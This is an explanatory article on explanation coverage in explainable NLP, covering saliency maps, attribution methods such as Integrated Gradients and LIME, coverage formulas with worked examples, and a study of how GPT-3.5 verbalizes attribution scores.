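# Explanation coverage: whether explanations name the tokens a model relies on

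## What does an explanation of a text model's prediction consist of?

Explanation coverage measures how much of the input that mattered most to a text model's prediction also appears in an explanation of that prediction. It belongs to explainable natural language processing, a field that tries to show people why a text model produced its output. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, defined a coverage measure to check how much information remains when a row of numerical scores is turned into a sentence or two of English. A scoring method determines which parts of the input "mattered most", so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows where the scores came from and who or what wrote the explanation.

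In much of this research, the text model is a classifier, which reads a passage and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. A standard task is sorting film reviews into positive and negative. For example, a classifier might give the invented review "The plot is thin, but the film is a masterpiece" a 0.96 probability of being positive. An explanation of that output can take several forms, and the table shows three of them with invented numbers.

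| Form | What a person sees |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | The (0.05) plot (−0.04) is (0.01) thin (−0.20) , (0.03) but (0.31) the (0.26) film (0.04) is (0.02) a (0.03) masterpiece (0.22) . (0.08) |
| Highlighted words | but, the, masterpiece |
| Sentence | The model rated the review positive because the reviewer calls the film a masterpiece. |

A heatmap normally shows the numbers as colours, such as red behind words that count towards the label and blue behind words that count against it. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) defines highlights as subsets of the input that explain a prediction. Software or human annotators can select them, and researchers call the annotators' selection a human rationale. An explanation written as a sentence can use words that are not in the input, and people tend to find it easier to understand. Feldhus and colleagues asked ten people with a background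 in computational linguistics to rate explanations of film-review predictions for ease of understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7. Heatmaps averaged 4.35, extracted words 4.00, and sentences written by the language model GPT-3.5 5.88.

The units in the heatmap are tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The review has ten words and two punctuation marks, which makes twelve tokens, though some models would split a rarer word like "masterpiece" into several tokens.

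Linguists sort words into two classes. Content words are the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry most of the dictionary meaning, here "plot", "thin", "film" and "masterpiece". Function words, such as "the", "is", "but" and "a", mainly do grammatical work. English has only around 150 of them, yet they make up about half of any ordinary text. The boundary between the classes is not exact. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), a study of authorship, points out that its field has no single authoritative list of function words: a famous analysis of the Federalist Papers used 70, while other researchers take the 100 or 200 most frequent words in their texts. Many programmers use a stop-word list, a ready-made list of very common words that software can filter out. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, identified function words with the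 English list in scikit-learn, a programming library. Such a list only approximates the class of function words. It may well include "not", and removing that word reverses the meaning of many film reviews.

The number beside each token is its attribution score, which expresses how much, according to a given method, the token pushed the model towards or against an outcome. A saliency map is the list of scores for all the tokens in one input. A score above zero counts towards the outcome and a score below zero against it, so in the example "masterpiece" pushes towards "positive" and "thin" pushes against it. The sign depends on which outcome the researcher picks. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) scored words by their effect on the correct label. For the review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", whose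 correct label is "negative", "revelatory" scored −0.90 because removing it brought the model closer to the right answer.

### How a method arrives at the scores

The explainer is the method that produces the saliency map. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts explainers into families, including methods that remove or replace tokens, methods that use gradients, and methods that fit a simple substitute for the model. Well-known examples are leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients, and LIME, respectively.

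Leave-one-out, the most direct method, scores each word by how much the model's output changes when that word alone is deleted from the review. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.96 to 0.56 without "masterpiece", the word scores 0.40. Li and colleagues used a relative version of this difference, computed on the logarithm of the probability and averaged over the test sentences that contain the word. "Masterpiece" ranked first in two of their three neural networks; in the third, which was also the least accurate, "pathetic" ranked first and "masterpiece" tenth. Deletion can understate the importance of redundant evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović print a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer won't waste any more words on it. If either remark is deleted, the verdict is still clear from the other, so each may look unimportant. Deletion may also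 produce a sentence unlike any in the model's training data, and part of the change in output may come from that.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deletes nothing. A neural network represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and a gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Looking at the gradient only at the actual input can mislead. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 as some number in the input grows, and then levels off. On the level stretch the gradient is zero, so the number would get no credit for a climb it caused entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore start from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and accumulate the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

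$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the model's output (say, the probability of "positive"), *x* is the input, *x′* is the baseline, *i* picks out one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For pictures the baseline can be a black image. For text Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no actual sentence. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 steps. A token's score is the total of the results for all the numbers in its embedding, and the scores of the whole input add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*). The twelve scores in the invented heatmap sum to 0.81, as they should if the model outputs 0.96 for the review and 0.15 for the baseline. Choosing a different baseline can change the scores.

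LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure. The program makes many copies of the review with random words missing and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, in which each word has one fixed weight and the weights of the words present are added up. Copies that resemble the original review count for more in the fitting. To keep the result readable, the linear model may use no more than *K* words. Their weights are the attribution scores, and all other words get no score. Since the copies are random, a second run can return somewhat different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty from more than one source.

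Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the input with the value 1, because that input determines the output as both rise from the baseline. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change from baseline to final value, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

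### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation can have either property without the other. They imagine a heatmap rigged to mark random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this heatmap because they would trust the model when the map looked sensible, even though the map would contain no information about which tokens the model had used.

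Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME then showed that one prediction rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. A human annotator would be unlikely to mark "Posting" as a reason to file a text under atheism, but the word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The map had revealed a real defect in the classifier. Looking odd is therefore not enough reason to reject a map that puts a comma or "the" at the top.

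People also can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting the map more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need an explanation. Sun adds that there is no observable record of a model's reasoning to compare an explanation with, so researchers have to use indirect tests. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, point to work on predicting reoffending, college admission and credit, where unfaithful explanations could hide a model's use of race or gender. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies and so must lose something. They suggest asking whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose.

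Simulatability is how well a person or a second model can predict the explained model's output using the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it on 32 trained undergraduates, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions so that nobody could succeed by guessing the true label. On film-review excerpts, the students predicted the model's output about 63% of the time before they saw any explanations. LIME explanations raised that by one percentage point, well within the margin of error. On tabular data about people's incomes, the gain was 11 points. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, which is a good reason to treat plausibility and simulatability as separate properties.

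Human tests cost money, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the simulator, which tries to predict the explained model's outputs. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced their test items so that always giving the true label would score 0.5. Language models given only the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A good score can therefore come from a simulator that solves the task itself and happens to share many of the explained model's errors.

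### The chain from model to explanation

Feldhus and colleagues write the process as two steps:

$$e(W, m) = S, \qquad v(W, S) = S_V$$

The explainer *e* takes the tokens *W* and the model *m* and produces the saliency map *S*. A verbalizer *v*, which may be a fill-in-the-blanks template or a language model, then takes the tokens and the map and produces the explanation, a verbalization *S*<sub>V</sub> that puts the map into words.

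Information can be lost or changed at every link. The explainer probes the model only with artificial inputs, such as sentences with missing words or half-faded embeddings, and the model may treat these differently from ordinary text. The saliency map then keeps only one number per token, so it cannot show joint effects. In Sun's example of a fact-checking task, the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, but separate scores for the two tokens cannot record the match. "But" in the film review plausibly works in a similar way, since it shifts the emphasis from "thin" to "masterpiece".

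In the last step, the verbalizer again selects which tokens to mention, and it can also make mistakes. In one verbalization that Feldhus and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5 turned a reviewer's "good premise" into "bad premise". In another, for a news article, it presented "group" and "growth" as important although they had some of the lowest scores in the saliency map. Feldhus and colleagues use the term explainer-faithfulness for how accurately a verbalization reflects the map, whether or not the map is right about the model. A language model can also explain its own answer without a saliency map, but checking which tokens such a self-explanation leaves out requires computing a map separately.

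In the invented review, the map's two highest scores are for "but" and "the", and neither word appears in the sentence. The score for "but" is defensible because the word marks the contrast between "thin" and "masterpiece", and a model that ignored it might have trouble weighing one against the other. The score for "the" is harder to defend, but the model could have learned an accidental association, like the classifier that linked "Posting" with atheism. It is also possible that the model hardly used "the" and the explainer credited it with the influence of other tokens, in which case the sentence is right to omit it. Or perhaps the map is accurate, and the verbalizer left out the two most important tokens because "masterpiece" makes a better reason. Coverage is equally low in all of these cases, so it doesn't show whether the problem lies in the model, the map or the sentence. Sundararajan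 and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that would reliably separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method.

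## How is coverage calculated?

The calculation needs a saliency map and a list of the tokens that the explanation mentions. Suppose a classifier rates the review "The film was not a masterpiece but it worked." as positive, and an explainer returns these invented scores for that label:

| Token | The | film | was | not | a | masterpiece | but | it | worked | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
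| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Suppose also that the explanation gives two words, "masterpiece" and "worked", as the reasons for the rating.

### Mass coverage

Mass coverage is the share of the total attribution that belongs to the tokens an explanation mentions. Feldhus and colleagues add up the absolute scores of those tokens (the scores without their minus signs) and divide by the norm of the saliency map:

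$$\text{Coverage}(S_V) = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} |s_i|}{\lVert S \rVert}$$

Here *M* is the set of tokens that the verbalization *S*<sub>V</sub> mentions, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*. A norm measures the overall size of a list of numbers. There are several kinds, and Feldhus and colleagues do not specify which they mean. The most sensible reading is the sum of the absolute scores, because an explanation that mentions every token then has a coverage of exactly 1, or 100%.

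In the example, that sum is 1.50. "Masterpiece" and "worked" account for 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, so the explanation's mass coverage is 0.35/1.50, or 23%. If it mentioned "but" and "worked" instead, its mass coverage would be 0.65/1.50, or 43%.

Other readings give figures that are hard to interpret. The Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the summed squares, is 0.58 here, so an explanation that listed all ten tokens would cover 258% of the map. An early version of the paper by Feldhus and colleagues divides by the plain sum of the scores. The −0.20 for "not" then cancels some of the positive scores, which reduces the denominator to 1.10, and the full list covers 136%. With Integrated Gradients, the result can be much further from 100%, because the denominator is close to zero whenever the model's outputs for the review and the baseline are nearly the same.

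Squaring the scores also removes the minus signs. To trace the words of a generated answer back to the input, *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) squares its scores and then rescales them to sum to one. This keeps the maximum at 100% but gives large scores more influence. In the example, coverage of "but" and "worked" would rise from 43% to 66%, while coverage of "masterpiece" and "worked" would fall from 23% to 22%.

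For their experiments, Feldhus and colleagues used a variant called Cov<sub>+</sub>, which leaves out all negative scores:

$$\text{Cov}_+(S_V) = \frac{\sum_{i \in M,\; s_i > 0} s_i}{\sum_{i:\; s_i > 0} s_i}$$

They were explaining only the label the model predicted, and they note that human annotators also tend to mark only the words that support one outcome. In the example, leaving out "not" reduces the denominator to 1.30. An explanation that names "masterpiece" and "worked" now gets 0.35/1.30, or 27%, and one that names "but" and "worked" gets 50%. The disadvantage is that an explanation gets no credit for correctly reporting that "not" counted against the positive rating.

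Each token contributes its own share to the total, so a coverage figure can be broken down by token. For example, one film review in the IMDb dataset contains the words "i love this film and i think its totally unique". The verbalizer that Feldhus and colleagues built from fill-in-the-blanks templates selects "i love this" as the review's most important phrase, with 54% of the positive attribution. "This" contributes 25 points, "love" 17 and "i" 12. Nearly half of the phrase's coverage comes from "this", a word few people would give as a reason for liking a film.

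Mass coverage is hard to compare across explainers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 of them said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. For example, if LIME is limited to five words, an explanation that mentions those five covers 100% of its map. Integrated Gradients normally scores every token, so the same explanation would cover less of its map even if both methods agreed on the five most important words.

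### Top-k coverage

Top-k coverage uses only the order of the scores and ignores their sizes. It is the share of the *k* highest-scored tokens that the explanation mentions:

$$\text{Coverage@}k = \frac{|M \cap T_k|}{k}$$

*T<sub>k</sub>* is the set of the *k* top tokens, and the numerator counts how many of them are also in *M*. Before anyone can apply the formula, they have to decide whether to rank by positive score or by absolute score. In the example, the top three by positive score are "but", "worked" and "a". By absolute score they are "but", "worked" and "not", because the −0.20 for "not" is larger in size than the 0.16 for "a". The choice makes no difference to the two explanations considered so far, but it does for one that mentions "not" and "worked":

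| Words mentioned | Mass coverage | Cov<sub>+</sub> | Top 3 by positive score | Top 3 by absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece, worked | 23% | 27% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| but, worked | 43% | 50% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| not, worked | 30% | 19% | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

By either absolute measure, "not, worked" beats "masterpiece, worked". Under Cov<sub>+</sub> it loses.

Coverage also depends on *k*. "But" and "worked" cover all of the top two tokens, two thirds of the top three and 40% of the top five. A tie can make the result arbitrary. "Film" and "masterpiece" tie for fifth place by positive score, so the top-5 coverage of "masterpiece, worked" is 20% or 40%, depending on which the software lists first. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) proposes choosing *k* separately for each input.

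Krishna and colleagues use the same formula, which they call feature agreement, to compare two explainers. They take the *k* features with the highest absolute scores from each, count the features in common and divide by *k*. Treating one explainer's list as the explanation shows roughly how much top-k coverage depends on the choice of map. On a classifier of news articles, with *k* set to 11, a quarter of the average text length, two closely related gradient methods had a feature agreement of 0.61, one of the better results. So explanations that named exactly the top 11 words of one method would have an average top-11 coverage of only 61% under the other.

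### The best possible score and the score expected by chance

An explanation that mentions only two words can't cover much of most maps, even if they are the best two words. The maximum coverage with *m* words is the share held by the *m* largest scores. For Cov<sub>+</sub> in the example, the maximum is 0.40/1.30 = 31% with one word, 0.65/1.30 = 50% with two and 0.81/1.30 = 62% with three. "Masterpiece, worked" therefore reaches 27% out of a possible 50%, a little over half. Feldhus and colleagues plot a maximum of this kind, the coverage of the top *k* tokens themselves, alongside the results for their verbalizations. For top-k coverage with three tokens, a two-word explanation can name at most two of them, so its maximum is 67%.

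The maximum possible mass coverage depends on how concentrated the scores are and which kinds of words the verbalizer uses. The example has three content words, "film", "masterpiece" and "worked". If the verbalizer mentions only content words, the most it can cover with two words is 0.35/1.30, or 27%, which "masterpiece, worked" achieves. All three together would reach only 0.45/1.30, or 35%. A low score here doesn't indicate how well the verbalizer chose among content words, because the map gives most of the attribution to other tokens.

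An explanation can cover a fair amount of attribution by luck. If two of the ten tokens are drawn at random, each token has a 20% chance of being drawn. On average, the draw therefore covers 20% of the absolute attribution, 20% of the positive attribution, and 0.6 tokens out of the top three. In general, *m* random tokens out of *n* have an expected coverage of *m*/*n*.

By this standard, the 23% mass coverage of "masterpiece, worked" looks poor. Of the 45 possible pairs of tokens, 15, including this one, have at least 0.35 of the absolute attribution, so a random pair would do as well or better one time in three. Containing at least one of the top three tokens is also easy, since 24 of the 45 pairs do. By contrast, "but, worked" is the best of the 45 pairs.

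Rescaling the score so that the chance level becomes 0 and the ceiling becomes 1 combines the two yardsticks. For Cov<sub>+</sub>, "masterpiece, worked" then gets (27 − 20)/(50 − 20), or about 0.23, and "but, worked" gets 1. The chance level assumes that all ten tokens are equally likely to be chosen, but a verbalizer that avoids punctuation chooses from fewer than ten. A comparison with random content words may therefore be fairer for testing whether the verbalizer used the map at all.

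Real texts are longer, which lowers the chance level for an explanation of the same length. Feldhus and colleagues print a film review of about 50 tokens, which they say the classifier wrongly rated positive. The span "way the story is good" has a Cov<sub>+</sub> of 27.6%, almost the same as "masterpiece, worked". Five random tokens from this review would cover roughly 10% on average, so the span covers nearly three times as much as expected by chance.

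A long explanation of a short text can get high coverage by chance. The template verbalizations in the same study averaged 23 words for news articles of 39 words. Some of those 23 words belong to the template, but an explanation that quoted a random half of an article would cover about half of the attribution. Feldhus and colleagues included an input in their study only if Cov<sub>+</sub> was at least 15%, to exclude maps with very evenly spread attribution. This threshold does not account for length, so a long quotation from a short text can pass it easily.

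### Matching the explanation to the input

All of these formulas require knowing which tokens the explanation mentions. For the template verbalizations, the program selects tokens by their position in the input, copies them into the template and sets them off with special quotation marks, so every copied word has a known score. GPT-3.5's sentences come without a record of which input tokens they mention, so Feldhus and colleagues matched them to the input automatically, by simple counting and by taking the intersection of two sets of words. This is fast, but it can go wrong in several ways.

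Matching the words of an explanation against those of a review can overstate how well the explanation covers function words. The explanation "The words 'masterpiece' and 'worked' make a positive rating likely" contains "the" and "a" only for grammar, but both also occur in the review, so a program that intersects the two sets of words will count them as mentions. This raises mass coverage from 23% to 37%. It also doubles top-3 coverage from one third to two thirds, because "a" is one of the three top tokens by positive score. The error is systematic, since almost any English sentence contains some articles and prepositions. Removing all stop words before matching does not solve it, because the program would then miss real mentions, such as "the word 'but' was decisive". The safest approach is to count a function word only where the explanation quotes it or clearly discusses it.

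Split words cause errors in the other direction. The classifiers in the study by Feldhus and colleagues are built on the language model BERT, which splits "droopy" into "dr", "oop" and "y". An explanation that mentions "droopy" matches none of these pieces exactly. A sensible remedy is to convert the scores for word pieces into scores for whole words before comparing anything, as *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* does. The word's score still depends on the order of operations. If two pieces score 0.30 and −0.20, adding them first gives the word 0.10, while taking absolute values first gives it 0.50.

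When a word occurs more than once, mentioning it doesn't show which occurrence the explanation refers to. In the review that praises Madonna, the "i" before "love" has 11.5% of the positive attribution, and the "i" before "think" has 1.7%. An explanation that mentions "i" could be credited with either share or their sum. In the review about the leading actress, "film" appears twice among the five highest-scored tokens. One mention of "film" gives a top-5 coverage of 20% or 40%, depending on whether the matching rule counts one occurrence or both. Set intersection discards repetitions, so a program that uses it needs a separate rule for assigning the score.

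Language models also tend to reword their input. Feldhus and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 corrected typing errors and replaced words with synonyms. If an explanation of the example said that the film "succeeded", a reader would understand this as a reference to "worked", but exact matching would not count it. An alternative is to match words by meaning. BERTScore, for instance, compares words by their embeddings and can detect that different words are related. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* tried it on the related task of finding supplied arguments that an answer had dropped, and the results were similar to those of plain word matching. Matching by meaning could also count opposites as matches, since words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings.

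The most serious failure of coverage is that it does not detect errors in polarity, the direction in which a word counts. If an explanation claims that "not" made the model more confident in the positive rating when the map shows the reverse, it still gets the full 0.20 in mass coverage. An explanation that says the reviewer "calls the film a masterpiece" matches the token but misreports the review. When GPT-3.5 turned "good premise" into "bad premise", the word "premise" still matched. Feldhus and colleagues treat such polarity errors as violations of explainer-faithfulness, but they can even raise coverage if the wrong word occurs elsewhere in the text.

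Krishna and colleagues define a stricter measure that would help here, sign agreement, which counts a shared top feature only if both explainers give it the same direction. Of their 25 interviewees, 19 said that direction was a critical piece of information. A coverage measure could adopt the same rule and count a token only if the explanation describes its effect correctly. A person or a trained program would then have to read each explanation, because a list of matched words does not include how the explanation describes their effects. Krishna and colleagues also define rank agreement, which requires a shared feature to have the same position in both lists. Coverage ignores order too, so an explanation that wrongly calls "worked" decisive and "but" a minor factor scores the same as one that puts them in the right order.

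### Precision, Jaccard overlap and human rationales

Top-k coverage is called recall in information retrieval, where it means the proportion of wanted items that a search finds. Recall never falls when an explanation gets longer, so an explanation can get a perfect score by repeating the entire input. Precision corrects for this by dividing the number of hits, the top-k tokens that the explanation mentions, by the total number of tokens it mentions. Jaccard overlap, also known as intersection over union, divides the number of hits by the number of different tokens in the top-k set and the explanation combined. The table uses the top three tokens by positive score.

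| Words mentioned | Top-3 coverage (recall) | Precision | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece, worked | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| but, worked | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| all ten tokens | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Precision has the opposite weakness, because an explanation that mentions only "but" has a precision of 100%. If both sets have exactly *k* members, as in feature agreement, precision and recall are equal. Explanations written as sentences rarely mention exactly *k* tokens, so it makes sense to report coverage with either precision or the length of the explanation.

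Other researchers compare explanations with human rationales. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark that collects such rationales for several language tasks, measures agreement with them separately from faithfulness. Agreement can be calculated in the same way as coverage, but with the tokens a person marked in place of those the model relies on. Suppose an annotator marks "it worked" as the reason the example review is positive. An explanation that mentions only those two words agrees perfectly with the annotator, but its mass coverage is only 0.33/1.50, or 22%. An explanation that mentions "but" and "worked" has almost twice the coverage, though its Jaccard overlap with the human rationale is just one third.

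*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations, 119 of which compare explanations with reference answers in a dataset. It classifies the comparison as a test of plausibility if people supplied the reference. The comparison can test faithfulness if the researchers built the data so that only one feature determines the label, for example by planting a trigger in the input. Coverage measures how much of the map appears in the explanation. The map is taken as given, so coverage tests neither plausibility nor faithfulness.

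*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses the same formula as mass coverage to evaluate heatmaps of medical images. It calculates the share of a heatmap's total attribution that falls inside regions where experts have marked signs of disease. These regions correspond to the tokens an explanation mentions, but here they are the trusted reference for judging the heatmap. Mass coverage instead relies on the attributions to judge the explanation.

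"Coverage" also has other meanings. *Double Trouble* (2021) uses it for how many tokens a saliency method highlights, regardless of their scores. In short film reviews, leave-one-out highlighted 40% of the tokens, and a variant in which a language model replaces the removed word highlighted 30%. Dembinsky and colleagues use it for whether a method can provide an explanation for every case. In research on what a network's individual neurons respond to, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) defines "explanation coverage" as the percentage of samples matching an explanation's label for which the neuron's activation falls within a given range.

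## What happens to the top-scored tokens when a saliency map is put into words?

In the study that defined coverage, Feldhus and colleagues also observed that explanations leave out function words. They turned each saliency map in one set into English in two ways and checked how many of the highest-scored tokens appeared in the text. The two verbalizers were a program that copies words from the input into ready-made sentences and GPT-3.5, which had no set wording to follow.

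The maps explain two classifiers built on BERT. One labels IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorts articles from the AG News dataset into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The scores come from Integrated Gradients with 25 steps, near the low end of the usual range. Feldhus and colleagues selected 80 reviews and 120 articles, with equal numbers for each true label. They chose the texts so that the classifiers were wrong on 20 reviews (25%) and 56 articles (46.67%). They limited each text to 80 tokens because human annotators had to read them all.

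The 15% minimum for Cov<sub>+</sub> is the filter that matters most for coverage. A text passes only if the template method can find a snippet above that threshold, so the sample favours texts that suit the template method. The sampled texts are also short and have fairly concentrated scores, while most IMDb reviews are much longer than 80 tokens. The gap between the two verbalizers could be different on unselected reviews.

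### The template method

The template method looks for small groups of tokens with high scores. It moves a window along the text one token at a time. At each position, it tries a series of patterns that keep some tokens in the window and drop the rest.

Convolution search uses patterns with gaps. A five-token window allows 25 ways to keep two, three or four tokens. In the previous section's example, "The film was not a masterpiece but it worked.", when the window is on "a masterpiece but it worked", one pattern keeps only the third and fifth tokens. This gives "but … worked", with a total score of 0.65. Span search keeps only an unbroken run in the middle of the window. When the window moves one step further, span search finds "but it worked", with a total of 0.73.

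The program then discards snippets with low average scores. For film reviews, it compares a snippet's average score per token with the average of the text's highest scores. If "highest" means the top 40%, the threshold in the example is 0.238. "But … worked" averages 0.325 and "but it worked" 0.243, so both pass. "Masterpiece but it" averages 0.193 and fails. For news articles, a snippet's average must also exceed a cut-off based on how widely the scores in that text vary.

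The program takes five candidates from each search and the five highest-scored single tokens. It joins neighbouring candidates into longer phrases, recalculates their coverage and keeps roughly the top quarter. It then inserts these into a template such as "The words … and … are most important." If no candidate qualifies, it uses the best single phrase. The procedure takes less than two minutes for 25,000 reviews on an ordinary processor.

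Feldhus and colleagues accept that a phrase can give lower coverage than a list of the top tokens, because they think people find phrases easier to interpret. In the example, "but it worked" covers 56% of the positive attribution, while the three highest-scored tokens, "but", "worked" and "a", cover 62%. In the review that praises Madonna, the phrase loses no coverage because the three highest-scored tokens, "this", "love" and "i", are next to each other.

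The program doesn't consider word class, so a high-scoring function word is as eligible as a high-scoring noun. A function word can also be included without a high score. In the example, "it" scores only 0.08 but appears in the phrase because it stands between "but" and "worked". A verbalizer that quotes isolated words will therefore tend to mention fewer function words than this method, even if it treats them like any other words.

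### The instructions for GPT-3.5

Feldhus and colleagues gave the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 the text with a score in brackets after every word, rounded to two digits, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)". They had first supplied the words and the scores as two separate lists, but GPT-3.5 then attached scores to the wrong words more often.

The prompt also includes the predicted label and a note that the scores were calculated after the prediction and indicate how important each word was for that label. The instruction to GPT-3.5 is to explain briefly, from the scores, why the classifier predicted the label. The prompt contains no sample answers and doesn't require a particular format.

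The prompt doesn't ask for the highest-scored words, so an answer that names a few sensible words and omits a high-scoring "the" follows the instructions but loses coverage. This makes it hard to tell whether GPT-3.5 couldn't report the highest-scored words or left them out because it wasn't asked for them.

Feldhus and colleagues also removed the classifier's label and closely related words from the explanations, because their annotators had to guess the label. In the news explanations, they replaced words GPT-3.5 had written, such as "finance", "economics" and "technology", with a placeholder. Some of these words could well be among an article's top tokens. Feldhus and colleagues do not state whether they measured coverage before or after this step.

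### What the coverage comparison supports

Feldhus and colleagues plot the coverage of both verbalizers against the maximum set by the top *k* tokens. For each dataset, they also plot how many verbalizations mention the top-ranked tokens. They conclude that GPT-3.5 focuses less on the most important tokens when these "might not be intuitive for recipients, such as function words".

The plots are direct evidence for only one of that sentence's two claims, that GPT-3.5 mentions fewer of the top tokens. Feldhus and colleagues give function words as an example of what GPT-3.5 leaves out. The example is plausible, since "this" was the highest-scored token in the Madonna review, but they report no count by word class, so we can't tell how many of the missing tokens were articles, pronouns, commas or ordinary nouns.

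Several other things could lower GPT-3.5's coverage. It may have quoted fewer words than the template method, which favours long spans. It could also have lost some matches through rewording, and some content words through the removal of label words. Accidental matches with articles and prepositions raise its coverage instead. If the plots include these matches, GPT-3.5 deliberately mentioned even fewer function words than its coverage suggests.

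Counting function words separately from other tokens would be simple. For each text, one could take the five highest-scored tokens, note which are function words, and record whether the explanation actually refers to each one. One should compare tokens of the same rank. Otherwise, GPT-3.5 might seem to omit function words when it was only omitting lower-scored tokens.

### Errors in what GPT-3.5 did mention

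GPT-3.5 also departed from the map in ways that coverage misses or misjudges. For a business article, it presented "group" and "growth" as important, words that people associate with business but that the map scored low. One article can't establish a pattern, but this error fits the authors' remark about function words, since in both cases GPT-3.5 would be choosing words that suit the label over words the map ranks highly.

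The copying errors are mostly harmless, and Feldhus and colleagues found no invented words in the explanations they showed to annotators. One explanation reworded "not reliable" as "unreliable". An exact match would count "not" as omitted, even though the prefix keeps its meaning. The change from "good premise" to "bad premise" is much worse, because it reverses what the reviewer wrote.

In the film reviews, GPT-3.5 sometimes confused a score below zero, which counts against the predicted label, with negative sentiment. It then explained that the classifier had predicted "negative sentiment" because of "high negative importance scores". By the authors' hand count, it interpreted negative scores correctly for 72.5% of the reviews and for all of the news articles. No news category has "negative" in its name, so the errors probably came from the word's double meaning rather than from a general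 inability to interpret negative scores.

In the same hand count, GPT-3.5 questioned the classifier's decision, without being asked to, in 55% of the misclassified reviews and 23% of the misclassified articles. It almost never questioned a correct decision. The prompt didn't reveal the true label, so GPT-3.5 must have compared the predicted label with its own reading of the text. When a verbalizer does this, the reasons in its explanation may come from that reading or from the saliency map. The annotators still rated GPT-3.5's explanations as the most helpful of the formats they saw.

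### Newer language models

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models describe attribution scores far more accurately. It is unclear whether they still leave out function words, because recent tests mostly use tabular data instead of text and usually give the model only the features it is supposed to mention.

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) developed the scoring method that much of this work now uses. They trained classifiers to predict, for example, whether a student would pass or whether a football team would win a man-of-the-match award. They then used SHAP to score each feature by how much it changes the output, on average, when added to different combinations of the other features. A language model received the four features with the largest scores, already sorted, and wrote a narrative of about ten sentences. GPT-4o extracted the rank, sign and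 value that each narrative gave for every feature, and a program compared these with the original table.

The extraction was reliable. It flagged all 60 narratives that the researchers had based on scrambled scores, and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones. GPT-4o's narratives got 90% to 98% of the ranks right, depending on the run, and about 98% of the signs. Narratives the researchers wrote by hand were about as accurate.

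These results depended heavily on the instructions. The full prompt included instructions to make each feature's rank and direction clear. With a shorter prompt that contained the same data but not these instructions, rank accuracy across four models fell from 82–93% to 64–80%, and sign accuracy fell from 96–99% to 77–92%. The prompt for GPT-3.5 also lacked such instructions, so a better prompt might raise its low coverage somewhat.

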